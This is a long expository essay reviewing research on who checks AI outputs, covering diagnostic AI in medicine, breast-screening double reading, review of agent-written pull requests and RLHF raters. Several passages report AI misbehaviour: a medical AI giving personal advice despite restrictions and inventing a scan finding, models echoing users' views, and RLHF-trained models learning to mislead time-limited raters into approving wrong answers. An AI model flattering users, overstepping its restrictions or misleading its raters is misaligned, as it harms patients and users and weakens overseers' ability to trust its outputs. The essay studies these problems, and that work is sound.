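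If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis because the AI suggested it, a colleague who checks the diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer may well catch the error, but if the symptoms themselves suggest the wrong diagnosis, the colleague may make the same mistake.

### Doctors who do better with advice

Researchers who plant errors measure how people handle bad advice, not whether people do better with a real system, which is usually right. In the Spanish simulation, doctors who saw the assistant's suggestions had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors who did not. The second group could not look anything up, however, and the assistant's maker employs at least one of the researchers.

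In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. Heart specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Assisted cardiologists also left out important content about half as often (17.8% compared with 37.4%).

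The cardiologists caught some of AMIE's mistakes. It once reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan reports, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. It also said that two measurements of the same heart must conflict, because it did not have the dates. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were correct, since the patient had been treated between the two scans. Defenders of self-verification expect the person acting on the output to catch this kind of error, although any colleague with the chart could have caught it too.

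In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported finding an invented detail that was probably clinically significant. That figure covers only what they noticed. The specialists' lower error count is better evidence that the checking worked overall, because it includes mistakes the cardiologists missed.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to protect the treating clinician's judgement is to have them record it before the AI's answer appears. In the puzzle experiment about sick aliens, people under time pressure accepted fewer bad suggestions when they had answered first. Trials with clinicians show that this approach has a drawback.

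In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's answers straight away, while others gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. Those who answered first rarely changed their minds. They agreed with the AI less often than the others did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and found the AI less useful. Unlike in the alien experiment, answering first did not take longer.

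This stubbornness helps if the doctor is usually right when the doctor and the AI disagree, because answering first then prevents more errors than it causes. If the AI is usually right, the doctor rejects good advice. In this experiment the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, yet those who saw its answers first improved only slightly, because they also followed it when it was wrong.

People can tell good AI advice from bad. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. They kept their correct answer about 84% of the time when the AI was wrong, but kept their wrong answer only about 41% of the time when the AI was right. However, their overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of people who received the advice in another way.

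Fogliato and colleagues also found that when radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had answered before seeing its output were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because committing to an answer had made them surer of it. Such a disagreement is a sensible time to bring in a second person, but the finding suggests that a hospital shouldn't leave that decision to the doctor who has just committed to an answer. It could send these cases to a colleague automatically.

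Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

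The AI's own answers scored 87%, higher than the doctors' unaided ones, so it isn't surprising that early exposure did no harm. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial provides little evidence about how either order would work with a less reliable system.

The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) also reports a problem with letting the doctor go first. The doctors pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI then tended to agree with them. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. The model had been instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but the instruction evidently did not work well.

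A doctor who shares their view with a chatbot and then hears it confirmed may therefore just be hearing their own view repeated. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the doctor's and the model's judgements separately before either sees the other's. A hospital could do this by running the AI on the case without the doctor's opinion and hiding the result until the doctor has answered. None of these trials tested that arrangement with language-model diagnoses, but the dog X-ray experiment worked similarly, since its AI never saw the radiologists' answers.

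Patients may also prefer doctors to form their own view before using AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations were averse to diagnostic AI unless the doctor had done this.

### A second reader for an AI's reading

Second reading in breast screening is a fairer test of separate verification than a check by a second nurse, because radiologists routinely read whole cases and researchers can find out later who had cancer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read them first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read every case with the boxes visible. They could accept or dismiss the boxes or add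 their own, and their decision was final.

The researchers randomly assigned each second reader to follow an AI or a human first reader, and also randomized whether the second reader knew which it was. The boxes looked the same either way.

Second readers were more critical of the AI's readings than of human ones. When first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If second readers corrected 30% of human errors, for example, doubled odds would mean that they corrected a little under half of the AI's. Yet final accuracy was lower when the AI read first.

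| First reader | First reader's accuracy alone | Final accuracy | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

(Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy breasts correctly cleared.)

Both results can be true because the AI made many more errors to begin with. Second readers improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points after the AI and by only half a point after a radiologist, but the AI started more than 10 points behind, so accuracy was still lower when it read first. These gains are approximate because the paper's full count of first readings contains more errors than the averages imply.

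Most of the AI's errors were false alarms. The researchers had set it to find about as many cancers as the radiologists, and at that setting its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. Second readers raised the AI's specificity by 8 points. They helped much less with cancers the AI had missed, raising sensitivity by less than 2 points, compared with more than 6 when the first reader was human.

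One reason is that second readers overruled the AI when it was right. In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked, while none dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked. Seven of the 13 knew they were dealing with an AI and six didn't, so knowing made little difference. They may have learned to distrust the AI's boxes after its many false alarms, or the boxes may have fitted these cancers poorly.

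Even among readings that were equally wrong, the AI's errors may have been easier to spot than colleagues' errors, so the comparison doesn't show that radiologists are more sceptical of machines. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognise as harmless, but only 21% of those over benign masses.

Disclosure is better evidence of scepticism, because the researchers randomly assigned whether second readers knew who or what had gone first. When they knew, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. These appear to be shares of all readings, because second readers corrected 48% of the first readers' errors (213 of 446). Telling the checker that an output came from an AI is easy, and it might have helped the lawyers in *Lacey* who unknowingly worked an AI's outline into their brief.

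Sossavi and colleagues' counts also allow a rough estimate of how much the two readers' misses overlapped. In 368 readings of breasts with cancer, the first reader missed 52 cancers and the second missed 45, including 32 that both missed. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared only about six. By the formula for two checkers, the correlation is about 0.6. Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, but the second readers had also seen the first reader's boxes, which may have led them to pass over the spots left unmarked.

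A human colleague's opinion can have that effect too. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as an AI's or a radiologist's.

The study can't show what to expect in ordinary screening, because well over a third of the women had cancer and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Weighted to a normal cancer rate, the results imply that doctors would call back 208 of every 1,000 women after an AI first reading and 168 after a human one. In a large Swedish trial, doctors called back only about 20 of every 1,000.

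### A reader who hasn't seen the boxes

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that kept the readings independent, which nurses rarely do in their double checks. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, the two radiologists met with a senior doctor to review the AI's findings and decide together.

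The two radiologists flagged 105 cancers. The AI flagged ten that both had missed, which raised the total by 9.5%, but it missed 13 that at least one of them had flagged. The radiologists and the AI seem to have missed different kinds of cancer. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively slow-growing type, while four of the 13 that it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

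The extra reader increased the number of cases discussed at the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264. It also increased the number of women called back for more tests from 689 to 838, which is 149 more recalls for ten more cancers found.

Lehnen and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing one radiologist with the AI. One radiologist and the AI would have found about 110 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, but the difference was not statistically significant. All these figures leave out cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed, so they make every combination look better than it was.

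### Letting AI decide who needs two readers

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested using an AI's risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as usual. For the other half, the AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

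In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) puts the reduction in reading workload at 44.2%. If that figure counts individual readings, nearly nine in ten mammograms in the AI group had only one human reader.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This measure, unlike a revert rate, includes many of the misses that nobody would have noticed on the day of screening.

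| | AI-guided reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that AI-guided reading did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit it was designed to test. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the absolute difference at 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women.

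The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from radiologists finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, rather than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

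MASAI is strong evidence that a health service can drop the second reader for most mammograms if an AI picks which ones, but it does not show that one reader is as good as two, because the AI group differed from the control group in several ways at once. The AI chose the cases for a single reader, showed that reader where to look, and sent the riskiest cases to two people. A programme that removed the second radiologist without using AI in these ways might do much worse.

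The trial also does not compare checking by the person who acts on the AI's output with checking by someone else. The single radiologist both checks the AI's marks and acts on them by deciding whether to call the woman back, but another doctor would treat any cancer. To isolate the second reader's contribution, researchers could give every radiologist the AI's marks and randomly assign the low-risk mammograms to one reader or two.

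Still, unlike the software companies' figures, MASAI's results come from a randomized trial, so the AI group was not made up of easier cases. And if the AI had often given low scores to women with cancers that a single radiologist then missed, there should have been more interval cancers in the AI group.

### Authorising an AI's plan

AI can also do the first part of a doctor's job and leave a physician to approve the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a restricted version of AMIE. The system questions the patient by text chat but must not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then writes up the case, proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician who took no part in the conversation reads and edits all this, then either authorises the message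 or asks for a follow-up consultation.

That physician is both actor and verifier, like the colleague who approves and merges someone else's patch, and is accountable for the decision. But they have never spoken to the patient, so they also have the main handicap of a separate verifier.

In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario also went to a primary care physician with only a few years' experience and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who worked under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians did not know whether a person or the AI had handled each case.

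Independent physicians gave the overall result, including the overseer's edits and decision, a good rating in 68.3% of the AI's cases, compared with 35.0% for the junior physicians and 43.3% for the nurses and assistants. They approved of the overseer's decision itself in only half of the AI's cases, though this was more than for either human group. When they disapproved, it was mostly because the overseer had not edited the notes properly.

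The overseers' edits improved the diagnosis in four of the AI's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. When junior physicians had written the notes, the edits improved the diagnosis in 12 cases. The overseers apparently had more to add to the weaker drafts, as the second readers did with the less accurate first readings. An automated grader judged the AI's first-choice diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the junior physicians. A checker who is less accurate than the system can easily do harm by changing its answers, especially if the checker doesn't know which ones are doubtful.

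The overseers also checked treatment plans, where the pattern was less marked. For example, they often added advice to seek more urgent care. The experiment also restricted the human groups to an unfamiliar way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues say it probably underestimates clinicians' abilities.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing one of the AI's cases than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. That would be a real saving, but it may not hold up because it comes from comparing two studies. The experiment also had no group of physicians who questioned the patient themselves and then checked the AI's draft, so it can't show what the overseers lost by not questioning the patient.

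Checking the AI's work after the consultation seems to have had drawbacks. In 10% of its consultations, the AI gave individual medical advice despite the restrictions, and the patient read it before a physician could check it. The AI also asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important. This was more than either human group managed, but an overseer can't tell from the transcript what the patient would have said about the rest. The overseer could ask for a follow-up consultation, but that would use up much of the time saved.

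## Code review of AI-written patches

A doctor who checks a diagnosis from software is plainly not its author. The invoker, the developer who asked an agent for a patch, is harder to classify. If the agent is the author, the invoker is reviewing someone else's work. If the agent is only a tool, the invoker is rereading their own work, and the patch has had no outside review until a colleague looks at it.

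### Author or second pair of eyes

Agarwal and colleagues show in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that this choice can reverse a finding. They collected the pull request histories, up to February 2026, of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. For each merged pull request, they recorded which people had taken part in the review discussion, then averaged the results across projects.

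| People in the review discussion | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the invoker (agent) or the author (human) | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is counted as a tool, only the last two rows are independent review, which 25.4% of agent pull requests and 48.0% of human ones receive. If the agent is counted as the author, the invoker's review is independent too, and the agent figure rises to 65.5%. Agent code therefore gets about half as much independent review as human code under the first definition and over a third more under the second.

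However, a person who invokes an agent, checks its patch alone and merges it is both acting on the output and verifying it, regardless of who counts as the author. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often a separate person looks at agent code.

Even the lower figure may be generous, because someone who takes part in a discussion hasn't necessarily read the code.

The share of merged agent pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests. But Agarwal and colleagues found that most of the change came from more pull requests getting some review, with only a modest shift towards involving a second person. Much of the new review may therefore be done only by the person who invoked the agent.

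Projects also seem to skip reviews selectively. Among projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, 69% of agent changes to tests went in without review, compared with 41% of refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think projects are judging which agent changes are risky, which would be an informal version of what the Claude Code team does with a classifier. But it may be unwise to skip review of tests, because if a team relies on them to check patches that nobody reads, a bad test can let later faults through.

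### How GitHub treats the invoker

When a repository requires approvals, GitHub treats the person who asked Copilot for a patch much like its author and does not count their approval. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this "ensures an independent review before merge".

In July 2025, GitHub did not let invokers approve these pull requests at all if the repository required approvals. By May 2026, it let them approve but did not count their approval. The colleague can still see that the invoker is satisfied, so the second review may not be strictly independent.

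The colleague might also be an AI. Approvals from GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can count if an administrator allows it, and GitHub (2026) announced in August that the reviewer can automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. When GitHub announced the approval feature, it did not specify whether Copilot's approval can count on a patch that Copilot wrote. If it can, an invoker could satisfy the rule without any other person reading the patch. Administrators can reduce this risk by choosing which files Copilot may approve, and any new commit cancels its approval.

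### Who presses merge

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones. Of those that were merged, submitters had merged 77.5% of the agent ones and 57.6% of the human ones themselves. Submitters often merge their own pull requests in open source, and they do so more often with agent pull requests.

The 77.5% figure is only an approximate measure of self-verification. It may include patches that a colleague approved before the submitter merged them. It also misses some self-merged patches, because Copilot opens pull requests under its own account, so someone who asks Copilot for a patch and then merges it isn't counted as the submitter. OpenAI's agent Codex produced about 65% of the agent pull requests, so the figure mostly reflects how people use Codex.

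Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for a human pull request and 2.8% lower odds for an agent one. They suggest that a long discussion of an agent's patch is a sign that it needs a lot of correction. It may also be easier to abandon a patch that took little human effort to write.

A merge reveals little about how carefully anyone reviewed the patch. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent pull requests, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code. Reviewers had done one or the other in 15.4%, and the rest were unclear. The 79.1% could include both good patches that a colleague read closely and bad ones that nobody read.

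Reviewers had visibly intervened in 29 of 49 pull requests from the coding agent Copilot but only one of 167 from Codex. Peralta and colleagues think the projects' habits explain part of this difference, since some projects have stricter checks and expect several rounds of review.

### Comments that steer the agent

If the agent's patch for the double charges fails a test, the developer might write "Copilot, fix the failing test" under the pull request. A human wrote that comment in a review discussion, but it's an instruction rather than a judgement of the code.

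Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, measured how often review comments steer an agent. Their rules flagged comments containing an agent's name and a command such as "fix" or "update", and the results matched manual labels on 96.5% of 800 comments. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, 25.9% of human comments on agent pull requests steered an agent, compared with 1.6% on human ones.

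People took part in 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But more of what they wrote on the agent pull requests was direction for the agent, so the similar participation rates don't show that agent code gets as much human attention as human code.

Steering and judging can overlap. A developer who tells the agent to handle refunds has probably noticed that the patch doesn't, and that kind of omission is hard to spot. Some of the other comments weren't judgements either, because Duma and colleagues put "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks" in the same category as detailed criticism. So the figures show a change in how people talk about agent code, but not how much less they evaluate it.

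The analysis also did not separate invokers from colleagues. Invokers probably write most of the steering comments, since they work with the agent. If so, part of what looks like review of agent code is the last stage of writing it.

### Approving more and commenting less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether people become less careful as they review more agent code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews requesting changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%.

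Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where people stop looking closely after many patches turn out fine. They also checked some other explanations. Pull requests did not get smaller. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. If better agents were the whole explanation, approval should have risen for all reviewers around the same time, but a reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the date did.

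But the reviewers may also have become better at using agents. The study did not separate invokers from other reviewers. Invokers with months of practice give clearer instructions and avoid tasks the agent does badly, so their later patches could deserve more approvals. Those patches would also need fewer steering comments, so the number of comments could fall even if invokers read just as carefully.

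Yu and colleagues give some weight to their finding that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. This is weak evidence of inattention, because a reviewer who approves a patch usually has less to write than one who wants changes. The study didn't measure code quality, as they acknowledge, so it can't distinguish careless approval from justified trust.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had growing backlogs and spent less time on each patch once they got to it. If they are right, the cause may be time pressure as much as habit, and a team could respond by sending people fewer patches.

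*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study, somewhat weakens the case for habituation. It examined 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers, measuring how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often a comment referred to specific code, and whether it asked a question or called for action. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but the comments stayed about as specific. None of the measures declined, and the average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

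Individual reviewers' comments did change over time, in different directions for different people. A program that used these changes to guess whether five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's comments was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". That's too unreliable for a manager to spot tired reviewers, and a change in what someone writes about doesn't necessarily mean a change in how well they check.

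### Why the studies disagree

Agarwal and colleagues found that people were reviewing more agent code, while *Habituation at the Gate* found signs that they were reviewing it less carefully. Both can be true, since a team that starts looking at every patch has less time for each one. The studies also cover different periods, and the habituation data end in July 2025, before most of the fall in unreviewed merges.

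Other disagreements come from how researchers choose projects. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of agent pull requests in their full sample, but for only 28.9% in the projects that also had human pull requests to compare. Quoting only one of these figures could suggest either that most agent code is reviewed or that most of it is not.

The share of pull requests that go unreviewed also depends on how projects are averaged. Suppose one large project merges 1,000 agent pull requests, 10% of them unreviewed, and nine small projects merge ten each, half of them unreviewed. Overall, about 13% of the pull requests went in without review, but if each project counts equally, the average is 46%. The table from Agarwal and colleagues shows 34.5% of agent pull requests with no human review, even though the overall rate had dropped to about 12% by the end, because it counts projects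 equally and includes the early months, when most agent pull requests got no review.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a review. Duma and colleagues treated pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no check at all. Their figures would therefore miss any review in which someone read the patch carefully, found nothing wrong and approved it without comment.

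Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Duma, Yoshioka, Peralta and Yu and their colleagues all used AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests, mostly from the first half of 2025. Any mistake in how AIDev identifies agents would affect all of their results. Agarwal and colleagues used a different collection and, like Duma and colleagues, found that people rarely review agent code without the help of the invoker or a bot, so the agreement between those two studies is more informative.

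### Looking for known bugs

These studies count reviews, comments and merges, but none counts the bugs that reviewers found or missed. A search found no controlled experiments in which invokers and separate reviewers look for the same known defects in AI-written code, though it may have missed some. For now, any claim that one group catches more bugs in agent code than the other is an inference.

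*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom system that inserted small, realistic bugs into code that students had asked an AI to write. The paper examines how students responded to these bugs and to the AI's own across 2,636 sessions. The researchers knew where the inserted bugs were, but they didn't show the same code to students who hadn't asked for it, so the study can't compare reviewers who requested the code with reviewers who didn't.

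*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one page count, every time. When spotting the bug required knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the field was and which model did the reviewing. In one case, the reviewer raised a plausible concern that was not the actual bug.

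Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but the pattern fits the argument for having the invoker check. A reviewer can recognise a textbook mistake from the code alone, but not a fault like the blocked repeat orders. The study found that the reviewer had been comparing the code with its written description, so a fault could go unnoticed if the description left out a fact.

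Researchers could feasibly run a proper experiment by planting faults in agents' patches before either the invoker or a colleague sees them. Each developer would be the invoker for some patches and the colleague for others, so differences in skill would even out. Half of the faults should be technical, and half should be failures to do what the task required. If the usual arguments are right, colleagues would be relatively better at catching the technical faults, and invokers at catching the others.

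### What people and AI reviewers comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed what human and AI reviewers wrote in 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what the code was for, discussed tests, and explained the project's conventions to each other.

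Asking a question such as "why does this reject the second order?" can uncover a fault that the person asking didn't know was there, but only if somebody can answer it. When an agent wrote the patch, that person is usually the invoker, provided they understood the patch. Developers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complain that agent code often comes without any reasons for its design, so reviewers have to reconstruct them.

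Of the review conversations an AI started, 85–87% ended after its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI's code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The AI suggestions they adopted also made the code longer and more complex than the human ones did. AI suggestions therefore seem less useful on average, but adoption rates don't measure correctness, because a developer may ignore a correct warning from an AI that they would have discussed if a colleague had raised it.

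People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code. Yu and colleagues reported a fall in comments, but they compared reviewers with their own earlier behaviour, not agent code with human code, so the two findings don't conflict. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or just more attempts to get the agent to fix something.

Most conversations in the dataset concern human-written code. People reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 conversations (2.3%), and agents did so in 928. In 94% of those 928, the agent reviewed its own work, which makes shared blind spots especially likely.

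### What developers say about their reviews

None of these datasets include companies' private code, so evidence about it has to come from surveys. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, of 377 people in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think their human reviewers can't cope.

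In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. But only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much it could break, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. If these answers are accurate, most companies review AI-generated code, but many reviewers can't judge its consequences.

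The 82% looks very different from the 61.4% of agent pull requests for which Duma and colleagues found no review. Companies may check more than open-source projects do, and respondents may overstate how much they check. The survey answer also covers reviews that leave no trace and invokers who read their own agent's patches, so it doesn't show how often a second person was involved.

It also doesn't show how deep the reviews were. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Those 11% may count as manual reviewers even though they rely mostly on automated tests.

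*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject patches just because an AI had written them. But before spending time on one, they wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond the standard automated tests, someone to answer questions, and a person who would look after the code once it was merged. In effect, they wanted the invoker to have checked the patch properly first.

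That fits the case for having both people check, although the invoker's evidence may also prime the colleague. Rahman and colleagues asked people what they want and how they decide, but did not test whether patches that come with this information end up with fewer bugs.

The LeadDev survey also asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it, and an automated system merges it. Of the reported answers, the most common was the person who requested the change, at 48%, while 14% chose the person who approved it. The low figure for approvers is not surprising, since a machine gives the approval in this scenario. Still, many respondents evidently think that requesting a change makes someone responsible for it, even if they never read it. That supports holding requesters accountable, but it doesn't settle whether they should also verify the code.

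CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who releases risky changes without asking for a review has to send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

Engineers under this rule can check their own work as long as they judge its risk well. The rule also gives them feedback on their own performance, which kept people from slacking in the experiments on shared monitoring. Its weakness is that a defect counts against someone only after it is found. Most companies would struggle to copy the rule or find out whether it works, because only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

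## Paid raters and end users as judges of model outputs

A wrong approval can do more damage when a company uses it to train a model than when it lets one faulty patch into one project, because the model learns to produce more answers like the approved one. Some of the approvals used in training come from paid raters, who check answers that other people will use. Others come from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down on the answers to their own questions, so the same person acts on the answer and verifies it.

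### How a rating becomes a reward

In RLHF, the second model that learns people's preferences is called a reward model, and it gives every answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 0.41 predicts a 60–40 preference. The company then trains the original model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

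Judges' random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a mistake that most judges make in the same direction ends up in the scores. Suppose users often write that antibiotics cure colds, and the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects them the rest of the time. If judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, that false answer gets the higher score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how training then changes the model, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.) If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(β × gap), where gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score and β measures how hard the company pushes the model towards high scores. In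 the antibiotics example, the model would agree 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5. If the judges had preferred the correction 60–40, training at β = 5 would have cut agreement to 5%. A slight preference among the judges can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot, in either direction.

When answers that agree with the user vary in score, a few terrible ones can outweigh many mildly pleasing ones. Suppose judges prefer nine in ten of these answers by 60 to 40 but reject the remaining tenth 99 times out of 100. The agreeing answers then score slightly lower on average than the alternatives, and light training on those scores makes agreement rarer.

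Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40%. On that minority of prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool made agreement more common, and training on the scores would have taught the model to agree with errors. On the other prompts, a larger pool made agreement rarer.

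### Knowing the need, liking the answer

A paid rater works from the company's instructions, and the company can train raters and drop careless ones. But the rater doesn't know why somebody asked the question. If a user asks for a letter to their landlord, the rater can only guess whether the draft fits the dispute, while the user knows. The rater may also not know the subject. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that people now ask models about topics that hired annotators may not be familiar with.

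Companies have less control over how carefully users rate than over how carefully paid raters do. *Users as Annotators* proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their past choices and training only on data from attentive users. That would remove a lot of random clicking, but it would do less about people who read an answer closely and like it because it flatters them.

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why judges might reward agreement. A judge may find the agreeing answer kinder without sharing the user's mistaken belief, or may share that belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so they conjecture that models trained on such ratings are more sycophantic than models trained on other people's ratings. This comparison is very close to the one between self-verification and separate verification,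 but they did not test the conjecture.

### Raters with three minutes

Separate raters can be fooled too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after the training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

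Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
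| Reading, reward model built from general user votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

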